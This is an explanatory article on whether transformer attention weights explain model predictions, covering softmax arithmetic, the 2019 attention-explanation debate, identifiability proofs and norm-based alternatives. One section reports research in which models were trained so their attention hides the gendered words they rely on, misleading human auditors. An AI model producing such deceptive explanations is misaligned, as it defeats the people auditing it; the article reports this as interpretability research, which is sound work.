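# Do attention weights explain what a transformer does? Attention, input attribution and concept attribution

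## What an attention weight is, and what it would have to show

Attention is an operation in neural networks that lets one part of an input draw information from other parts. It is the central component of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current large language models and many image models. Each time the operation updates one part of the input, it produces a set of numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, which determine how much the update takes from each part. Each weight corresponds to one word or image patch, so people often present the weights as an explanation. In a typical picture, each word of a sentence is coloured by its weight, and the darkest words appear to be the ones that caused the prediction. Whether the picture supports that reading depends on what the weights are arithmetically and on assumptions that people seldom state alongside it.

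### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are word pieces in a text or patches in an image. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and each position holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. At first, the vector encodes only the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors at all positions. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. It used vectors of 512 numbers and six layers in the encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence.

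Each encoder layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. Both have a residual connection, which adds the part's output to the vector that went in. A hidden state is therefore a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written to that position, setting aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into logits, the model's raw scores for the possible outputs, and a last step converts these into probabilities.

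The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in the original design. To update one position, a head computes a query vector q from the hidden state there. From the hidden state at each position j that it can draw on, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. Learned matrices produce all three. The rest is short:

- score: sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d
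- attention weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)
- head output: Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, 64 in the original model. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the second step into a region where training signals almost vanish, so they divided the scores by √d. Another learned matrix brings the head's output to the size of the hidden state, and the residual connection adds the result to the hidden state.

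The second line is the softmax function. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1, so giving one position more weight leaves less for the others. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value vectors determine what the information is. A heatmap of attention weights shows only where it comes from.

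### A head with three tokens

Suppose a model classifies the sentiment of the text "not good .", which has three tokens. When one head updates the last position, which holds the full stop, it can draw on all three positions, including the last one. Suppose the scores, after division by √d, are 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and 2 for the full stop.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Division | Attention weight |
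|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 / 11.107 | 0.090 |
| good | 1 | 2.718 | 2.718 / 11.107 | 0.245 |
| . | 2 | 7.389 | 7.389 / 11.107 | 0.665 |

The divisor 11.107 is the sum of the three exponentials. Each extra point of score multiplies a token's exponential by about 2.7, so a modest lead in score becomes two thirds of the total. A heatmap of this head would show a dark full stop, a paler "good" and a barely visible "not". That might be a correct account of why a review counts as negative, though most readers would find it strange.

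### How the weights came to look like explanations

The habit of reading weights this way began in translation, before the transformer existed. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their quality fell as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word, and their network computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word it produced. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

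"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" treated each weight as the probability that a given French word translates a given English one, and plotted the weights as grids of grey squares. The grids looked plausible. For "European Economic Area", the bright squares run in reverse because French puts the words in the opposite order. For "the man", which became "l'homme", the weight for the French article was split between both English words, which makes sense because the article's form depends on the noun.

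Translation suits this reading because a bilingual person can check which words correspond. Even so, the evidence consisted of four sample sentences and the observation that the alignments agreed with intuition. Bahdanau and colleagues also point out that each weighted vector held information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words, rather than about a single word. Saliency methods, which score each input word by its effect on the output, later recovered alignments better than attention did. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite this result from Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019).

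This reading spread to tasks where no such check exists. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) applied attention to image captioning and cited the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that their design might also make models more interpretable. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) described the weights as a direct indication of what is most important to a model, but urged great care in drawing conclusions from them.

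Attention weights are appealing partly because they are convenient. Attention supplies exactly one number per input token, as Bastings and Filippova note, and that number is available once the model has run. The patterns also often make sense. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recall a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues that found heads that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake". This finding describes what a head tends to do across many sentences. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, call this kind of explanation global and distinguish it from a local explanation, which accounts for one particular decision. Knowing that a head reliably follows grammar may not explain why the model classified a particular review as negative.

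Heatmaps are mostly used for the local purpose. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) show one for a negative film review in which the word "waste" stands out, and grant that it is tempting to hold that word largely responsible for the model's output. They state the underlying assumption, that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally tested it.

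### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

An input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced an output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the task as dividing credit or blame for a single prediction, where the prediction is one number, such as the logit for one class. Attention weights don't fit this description well, because an attribution is always for a particular output. Its scores for "negative" will generally differ from its scores for "positive", while the head above has the same weights for both. Sarpong and Commey also argue that every attribution method depends on choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Reading off attention weights involves no such choice, which leaves it unclear what quantity the weights estimate.

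A concept attribution scores concepts, rather than input tokens, for their influence on the output. A concept is a unit of meaning that people recognise, such as negation, paired with a variable inside the model that supposedly represents it. For "not good ." an input attribution has three entries, one per token, whereas a concept attribution might have one entry for "negation" and another for "praise". Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts first and compute their output from those.

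Explanations of either kind can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well they match what the model computes, and on plausibility, which is how convincing they look to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the forecast.

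Image classifiers provide a real case of the gap. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels, discarding negative signals on the way, and produces maps that highlight relevant-looking parts of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, from the top layer down, until nothing it had learned remained. The Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same, while maps based on plain gradients changed, so the Guided Backpropagation maps could not have reflected what the network had learned. They probably look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. The experiments show that a sensible-looking map is very weak evidence of faithfulness, but they did not test attention weights and don't show that attention fails in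 the same way.

Better decisions by people who use an explanation are also weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when they saw sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. Likewise, the dark full stop in the three-token example does not count against the head's weights. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it goes wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

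### Five premises

The claim that attention shows which inputs drove the prediction depends on at least four premises, plus a fifth for the stronger reading that people often end up adopting.

1. The output fixes the weights. In the example, no weights other than 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 would have given the same result.
2. A weight measures a contribution, meaning the signed amount that a position adds to the head's output or to a logit. The full stop would have to add about twice as much as the two words together.
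3. A position stands for its own token. Weight on the last position would have to be weight on the full stop, and on nothing else that the hidden state there has picked up.
4. The scores predict removal effects. A removal effect is the original output minus the output after someone deletes or replaces part of the input. Deleting the full stop should matter most, and deleting "not" should matter least.
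5. The highlighted inputs reveal the concepts that the model used. From the shading of "not" and "good", a reader could tell that the model represented negation and acted on it.

People disagree about how much the claim needs some of these premises. The 2019 dispute between Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*) centred on uniqueness. The premise about removal also assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind heatmaps in general, though they do not endorse it. The phrase "not good" is an obvious problem for it. "Good" favours a positive verdict by itself but a negative one after "not", so a single score for the word must leave out how its effect depends on context.

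Even in a model with a single attention layer, explaining the output by attention weights depends on the premises about uniqueness, contribution and removal, because each concerns the step from weights to output, and that step can fail with only one layer. The premise that a position stands for its token does hold in a one-layer transformer. The head reads the vectors that the tokens started with, so the position of the full stop can't contain anything from "not" or "good". Elhage and colleagues point out that in small models with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, once the weight is fixed, an attended position's effect on the output depends only on the token there.

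A second layer removes that guarantee. A second-layer head that reads the last position receives the full stop's own vector plus whatever the first layer added from the other two words, so a large weight there might reflect any of the three. The problem comes from mixing, the blending of information from many positions into each hidden state. In a transformer, extra attention layers are the usual source of mixing. The text classifiers in most of the early debate had the same problem with only one attention layer, because it sat on top of a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word.

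Depth also makes the other premises harder to satisfy. The original encoder has 48 heads, so even a three-token input yields 432 weights, and an analyst has to decide how to combine them before drawing a heatmap. Later layers can also amplify, cancel or transform what a head in an early layer adds before it reaches the logits.

The premise about concepts depends more on what the reader wants to know than on the number of layers, but it too matters most in deep models. In Elhage and colleagues' analysis, a one-layer model without feed-forward networks amounts to statistics about which token follows which, plus adjustments for one earlier token at a time. Such a model has little room between the tokens and the output to represent something like negation as a separate variable. Deeper models have that room, but a row of shaded words doesn't directly show how they use it.

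## Whether different weights could give the same prediction

The head with three tokens can reach the same result with very different weights. Suppose that a weight of 1 on "not" would push the logit for "positive" by −4, a weight of 1 on "good" would push it by +3, and a weight of 1 on the full stop would push it by +0.05. Two sets of weights then add the same amount to the logit (calculated before rounding):

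- original weights: 0.090 × (−4) + 0.245 × 3 + 0.665 × 0.05 = 0.407
- alternative weights: 0.290 × (−4) + 0.519 × 3 + 0.191 × 0.05 = 0.407

In a heatmap, the darkest word would be "good" under the alternative weights instead of the full stop, and "not" would have three times its original weight. The prediction is the same for both sets of weights if the rest of the model receives only the total.

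The alternative is easy to find because the three weights only have to sum to 1 and produce 0.407. Each extra 0.1 of weight on "not" requires about 0.137 more on "good", and both increases are taken from the full stop's weight. The weight on "not" can therefore rise from 0 to 0.370 as the full stop's weight falls from 0.879 to 0. A longer text has more weights, but they still have to meet only these two conditions.

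### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace looked for such alternatives in trained models. Their main model used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer computed a weighted sum of the hidden states, and a final layer turned that sum into a prediction. They trained these models on seven text classification datasets, on question answering, and on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they also trained models that processed each word separately before the attention layer.

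In the two-class tasks, these models have the same form as the example. The final layer in effect assigns each hidden state one number, and the score is the average of those numbers, weighted by attention. A film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 tokens on average. For a review of that length, the attention weights can change in 177 independent ways without changing their sum or the score.

Their first experiment compared the ranking of words by attention weight with two other rankings. It did not test whether different weights could give the same prediction. One ranking used gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The other used leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single word is removed. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical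 rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Where the table has two values, there is one for each class.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
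| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as ground truth, and they acknowledged that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower τ. But this noise should have lowered τ in the other comparisons too, and it did not. The much higher agreement in the last column suggests that mixing in the recurrent network explains the weaker agreement with attention.

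In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept each input's hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the weights among its words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review in which "waste" stood out, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, including some where one word had held most of the weight. Diabetes records were an exception. Shuffling often changed the prediction a lot for patients with the disease, probably because a few words are almost enough to identify it.

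In the third experiment, an optimiser searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The two sets in the three-token example are about 0.12 apart. The search often came close to the maximum, though again not for patients with diabetes. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

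### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the experiment on rankings convincing but objected to the other two, which shuffled the weights and searched for alternatives. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and the rest of the model has learned to use those weights. These two experiments bypass that layer. They show that the final layer can give much the same prediction with other weights, but not that any trained model would produce those weights. The search also treated each input separately, so it didn't have to find one set of parameters that worked across a whole dataset. Without a measure of how much weights vary between ordinary training runs, it is hard to judge how unusual the alternatives were.

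They proposed four tests of their own, which they ran on the two-class tasks with the same kind of BiLSTM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models in which every word had the same fixed attention weight. On the two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Some of the original evidence therefore came from tasks where learning the attention weights barely improved performance.

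**Variation over seeds.** One test compared eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters. On SST, the attention weights hardly varied. In the diabetes dataset, the attention weights for patients without the disease varied so much between ordinary runs that the alternatives found by the search looked less remarkable.

"Attention is not not Explanation" took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them, frozen, on a simpler model that processes each word separately. The simpler model performed better with these weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned for itself. This suggests that the BiLSTM's weights were not arbitrary, because arbitrary weights should not help a different model.

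They also used adversarial training to make a complete second model match the first model's predictions with different attention weights. The training loss was the distance between the two models' predictions minus λ times the distance between their attention weights, so a larger λ pushed the attention weights further apart. Unlike the search, this had to work for a whole dataset at once.

The last test largely succeeded. On IMDb, one such model's weights diverged from the original weights by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum. Its predicted probabilities differed by 0.022 on average, and its F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On SST, the weights could change a lot with almost no change in the predictions. The weights were harder to change on diabetes records, where the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the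 per-input search had exaggerated how freely weights can change, but confirmed that real alternatives exist for some tasks.

They then imposed the adversarial weights on the simpler model too. All values below are F1 scores.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Simpler model, uniform weights | Simpler model, BiLSTM's weights | Simpler model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
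| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On SST and IMDb, the adversarial weights performed worse than uniform weights. This is good evidence that ordinary training finds weights that reflect which words matter for the task, but weaker evidence that those weights are more faithful. The adversarial model had a recurrent network, which can carry information from "brilliant" to a neighbouring word's hidden state, where the attention layer can use it. Its weights could therefore accurately reflect which hidden states it uses and still work poorly in a model that processes each word separately.

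A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), fits that possibility. It estimated how much information the hidden states at each attention rank held about the output. With a BiLSTM and the same type of attention layer, higher weights tended to go with more informative hidden states, even when the weights were adversarially manipulated. The ranking was unreliable when weights were nearly equal. Because the study pooled hidden states of the same rank across a test set, its result describes what such a layer tends to do, not why it made a particular prediction.

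### Training a model to keep attention off the words it uses

If weights can change without the prediction changing, someone could choose them to mislead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose attention avoided certain words even though the predictions depended on them. They added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

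Here m is the total attention weight on the words in question. The penalty is zero when m is 0 and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues skewed the data so that gender was a useful clue. Without the penalty, a BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy and gave the gendered words 50.3% of its attention. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Removing the gendered words from the biographies lowered accuracy to 93.3%.

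They also tested BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, on identifying the gender of the person in a biography, with labels derived from the pronouns. BERT's accuracy was 72.8% without the pronouns and 100% with them. When the pronouns were included, its classification token, whose final hidden state determines the prediction, gave them 80.8% of its attention on average. The penalty reduced that share to below 0.001%, and accuracy was still 99.9%. On a sentiment task with an irrelevant sentence added to each review, however, the penalty lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed at about 90%.

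To find out how the BiLSTM did this, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent network had already passed the information to neighbouring positions. A model without a recurrent network fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so that a tiny weight still had a large effect.

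Three graduate students then judged highlighted biographies. With ordinary attention, they marked 66% of the predictions as influenced by gender. With the manipulated attention, they marked none, although that model relied on gender too. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 compared with 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Three people are too few to estimate how often auditors would be fooled, but even one such case shows that low attention to a word doesn't prove that a model ignores it.

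These experiments avoid the main objection to the search for alternative weights, because the trained models actually compute the misleading weights. They don't show that ordinary training produces the same mismatch. An auditor would need to know how a model was trained before relying on its attention, and outside auditors usually don't have that information.

### The proof for transformers

Apart from the work on BERT, this evidence comes from models with one attention layer, usually on top of a recurrent network. Serrano and Smith's 2019 erasure tests date from the same period of the debate. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also notes that the debate has mostly relied on encoder models for classification rather than language models that generate text. For transformers, there is a mathematical argument that does not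 depend on any particular dataset.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let n be the number of positions that a head can draw on and d the number of entries in each value vector. For each position j, let tⱼ be the vector that the head would add to the hidden state if it gave j a weight of 1. With weights aⱼ, the head adds Σⱼ aⱼ tⱼ. The weights are not identifiable if they can change by amounts cⱼ, not all zero, without altering this sum. Such a change must meet three conditions.

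1. The changes must cancel in the output: Σⱼ cⱼ tⱼ = 0. Every tⱼ comes from a value vector with d entries, so at most d of these vectors are linearly independent. If n is larger than d, some of them are combinations of others, and the solutions form a space of at least n − d dimensions.
2. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the changes must sum to 0. This is one more linear condition, and it leaves at least n − d − 1 dimensions.
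3. No new weight may be negative. Softmax weights are always greater than zero, so any solution works once it has been scaled down far enough.

Whenever n exceeds d by more than 1, infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce exactly the same head output, so everything after the head, including the prediction, is also the same. This is stronger than the experimental result, which allowed the output to change by 0.01.

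In BERT, d is 64, so the argument applies from 66 tokens upwards. In a head with d = 128 and a context of 100,000 tokens, the weights can vary in 99,999 independent ways, since they must sum to 1. Fixing the head's output removes at most 128 of these, so the free space has at least 99,871 dimensions.

The dimension gives the number of directions in which the weights can move, but not how far. Weights cannot be negative, so a change that lowers a weight already close to zero has to be tiny. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one position may therefore have alternatives that look almost the same as the original weights in a heatmap. Brunner and colleagues recognise this limit, which can leave no alternative at all when a single weight is 1.

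For short inputs, by contrast, a head's output can determine its weights. In a real head with three tokens and value vectors of 64 numbers, only one set of weights would normally produce a given output vector. The example has alternatives because it considers only one logit. In a real model, too, different weights may give the same prediction even when only one set produces the head's output vector.

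The main technical reply, from Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, is that the proof considers only the step from weights to output. The head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. With keys of 64 numbers, the table of scores for all pairs of positions can have at most 64 linearly independent rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternatives for each of a set of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. Every alternative would have needed a table with as many independent rows as the review had tokens, so the head could not have produced any of them.

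If the keys stay fixed, the weights for one position depend only on its query. In the large head above, the query typically also has 128 numbers, and matching the output imposes up to 128 conditions on them. By this rough count, the query generally has little or no freedom left, so nearly all of the 99,871 dimensions are inaccessible to the head. Different learned matrices would allow other weights, but they would make it a different model.

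This does not show that the weights are unique, because Bhardwaj and colleagues built their alternatives at random, and random alternatives are unlikely to meet a strict limit even if others could. They still conclude that weights may be non-unique. They also propose a design with value vectors of 512 numbers, which made the weights unique for inputs of up to about 380 tokens in a small one-layer model, with no loss of accuracy on most of their tasks.

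### Removing the part of the weights that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues also proposed splitting the weights into a part that has no effect on the head's output and a part at right angles to it, which they call effective attention. Effective attention gives the same head output as the full weights, and it is the same for all alternative weights that give that output. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it. A singular value decomposition (a standard matrix factorisation) of the value vectors gives the directions that have no effect, and subtracting the weights' components along those directions leaves effective attention.

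In the three-token example, both the original and the alternative weights have an effective attention of −0.065 for "not", 0.049 for "good" and 0.001 for the full stop. These numbers reproduce the output of 0.407, but they include a negative value and don't sum to 1.

BERT's heads often give much of their attention to a separator token that marks the end of a sentence. When Sun and Marasović replaced the weights with effective attention, the separator lost its prominence in most of their five tasks, while nouns, verbs and pronouns became more prominent. On one task, the share of heads with the vertical stripes typical of attention to separators fell from 27.9% to 11.5%. The classification token kept its prominence, although the original work had suggested it would lose it too.

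Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, objected that negative weights are hard to interpret. Their efficient attention removes only those changes in weight that sum to 0 and leave the output the same, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. In the example, both sets of weights again give the same result: 0.225 for "not", 0.431 for "good" and 0.344 for the full stop. These values look like an ordinary heatmap, but "good" has the largest weight.

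Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, but this is false. If three tokens change a logit by 0, 1 and −1, and their weights are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the projected weights are 0.333, 0.818 and −0.152. Naim and Asher tested the method on the recurrent classifiers from the 2019 debate, not on transformers. The original and projected weights gave nearly the same predictions, as the algebra implies.

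Both projections make the weights unique by choosing one representative from all the sets of coefficients that give the same output. Effective attention is the set with the smallest sum of squares, and efficient attention is the set with the smallest sum of squares among those whose coefficients sum to 1. Each depends only on the value vectors and the output, so any other information about the weights the head computed is lost. This makes the projections useful for finding weight that had no effect, such as much of the attention to BERT's separator, but they don't show where the head drew its information. Brunner and colleagues had considered the version that sums to 1 and thought it was unclear how to interpret it.

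### From "other weights would do" to "these weights do not explain"

Even if different weights could give the same prediction, it takes a further argument to conclude that the weights don't explain it. Naim and Asher offer a counterfactual one, in which a factor faithfully explains a prediction only if the prediction would have been different without it. If other weights would have given the same prediction, the actual weights fail this test.

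Even if different weights could give the same prediction, the model computed these weights and no others. Many different baskets could add up to a shop bill of 20 euros, but the total still comes from the items the customer bought, and an itemised receipt shows which ones they were. Attention weights can likewise be read directly from the model, so it doesn't matter much for an explanation that they can't be recovered from the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a related point when they say that attention offers an explanation, not the only one.

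The counterfactual test, as stated above, is also too strict. A review may contain three passages that would each be enough for a negative prediction. No single passage is then necessary, but it would be odd to say that none of them explains the prediction. Jain and Wallace concede that several explanations may be correct at once, though they would want a heatmap to show all of them.

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a second plausible explanation is no objection to the first. That is true, but people usually want a heatmap to show what drove the prediction, and being plausible doesn't establish that. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that when an explanation has to meet this stricter standard, it matters whether a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction.

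The debate often failed to distinguish between finding that different weights can give the same prediction and finding that the prediction hardly depends on the weights at all. In the three-token example, different weights can give the same prediction, but the head's output still depends strongly on the weights. Assigning the same three weights to the words in other orders gives outputs from −2.38 to 1.65, and three of the five other orders reverse the sign. In the shuffling experiment, by contrast, most rearrangements barely changed the predictions of many of the classifiers. For those classifiers, a heatmap of particular weights explains very little about why the model decided as it did, even though the model did compute those weights.

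On this reading, the claim about attention doesn't require the weights to be unique. It requires only that the prediction depend on them, which varies with the model and the task. This dependence holds fairly well for the diabetes records but not for the two news datasets. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) found similar variation in fake speech detection. It compared attention with the effects of interventions in two settings that used the same attention mechanism. The correlation was 0.62 in one and −0.28 in the other, where it was not statistically significant.

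Training can favor one attention pattern even when others would work equally well. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), several patterns would have solved an artificial task equally well, including some in which every head spreads its weight over several positions. Training consistently arrived at the pattern in which the heads divide the positions between them. Researchers could learn something from this regularity about how the model solves the task, even with proof that other weights would also work.

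Two models can have nearly the same attention heatmap for a sentence and still depend on its words in different ways. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models of different sizes and found that they agreed closely on which tokens received attention. They agreed much less on how removing those tokens changed the output, especially on the direction of the change.

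## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

Even when a prediction depends on the attention weights, what a position adds depends on both its weight and the vector that the head multiplies by that weight. The vector can be long or short, and it can raise or lower a given logit. In the three-token example, each token's contribution to the logit for "positive" is its weight times the effect it would have at a weight of 1.

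| Token | Attention weight | Effect at a weight of 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.090 | −4 | −0.360 |
| good | 0.245 | +3 | +0.734 |
| . | 0.665 | +0.05 | +0.033 |

The full stop gets the most attention but contributes the least. "Not" has about a seventh of the full stop's weight, but its contribution is almost 11 times as large. That contribution is also negative, and a heatmap of the weights would not show that "not" and "good" have opposite effects.

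### Measuring the length of what a head adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the whole product instead of the weight. Let tⱼ again be the vector that a head would add to the hidden state if it gave position j a weight of 1. With a weight of aⱼ, the position adds aⱼtⱼ, and the proposed measure is the length of that vector:

‖aⱼtⱼ‖ = aⱼ‖tⱼ‖

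The double bars stand for the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If every tⱼ in a head had the same length, the norms would rank positions as the weights do. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

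BERT's classification token, separator token, full stops and commas had remarkably large weights but generally contributed little, so the invented full stop with a large weight and tiny effect is fairly realistic. For the separator, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), while for ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were about the same.

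These results support a guess Clark and colleagues made in 2019, that BERT's heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add. The same paper found that changing the weight on the separator did not affect BERT's predictions of missing words, as one would expect if the vector there is short.

Kobayashi and colleagues also returned to translation, where people can check the result. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or norm. At each step, the model reads the last English word and predicts the next one, so they tried matching the attention with each of these two words. The table gives the alignment error rate in the best layer, where lower is better.

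| Measure | Matched with the word produced | Matched with the word taken in |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Norms did better than weights both times, partly because the end-of-sentence marker had large weights and short vectors. They also beat the saliency method of Ding, Xu and Koehn. But the choice of English word, either the one taken in or the one produced, mattered more than the choice of measure. Norms were not a reliable guide to which layer to use. The layer with the largest average norm had an error rate of 25.0 when matched with the word taken in and 83.0 when matched with the word produced.

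Agreement with human alignments also tests plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model doesn't have to rely on the words that a bilingual reader would pair up. The stronger argument for norms is that the head adds aⱼtⱼ, and the weight aⱼ leaves out tⱼ.

### Direction and sign

A norm is never negative, and it does not depend on the output being explained. In the example, where only one logit matters, the norms are 0.360, 0.734 and 0.033. They rank the tokens correctly by size, but they make "not" look like a second reason for a positive verdict.

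Real hidden states have hundreds of entries, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the logit being explained. Suppose the vectors in the example had a second entry that did not affect the logit for "positive", with a value of 6 for the full stop and 0 for the two words. The full stop's norm would be about 0.665 × 6, or 3.99, more than five times that of "good", but its contribution to the logit would still be 0.033. The extra length might affect another output or a later layer, so an analyst may have good reason to count it when measuring how much information passes through the head, but not when explaining this verdict.

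Long vectors can also cancel when they are added. Kobayashi and colleagues account for cancellation between heads in a layer by adding the heads' vectors for each position before measuring the length of the sum. Vectors from different positions can cancel too, as those for "not" and "good" partly do, but measuring the length for each position separately does not show this.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, examined how often explanations get the sign wrong. Their test takes the token with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and removes it. It then measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

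ΔC = confidence with the token − confidence without it

If the score and ΔC have opposite signs, the explanation fails for that input. Attention weights are never negative, so they fail whenever removing the most attended token makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues averaged over three kinds of removal: deleting the token, zeroing the attention to it, and replacing it with a mask or an empty vector. They tested nine scoring methods on nine datasets. The table shows how often three of the methods and random scores failed.

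| Score | Recurrent, convolutional and other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention weights | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Weights × vector length | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Weights × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

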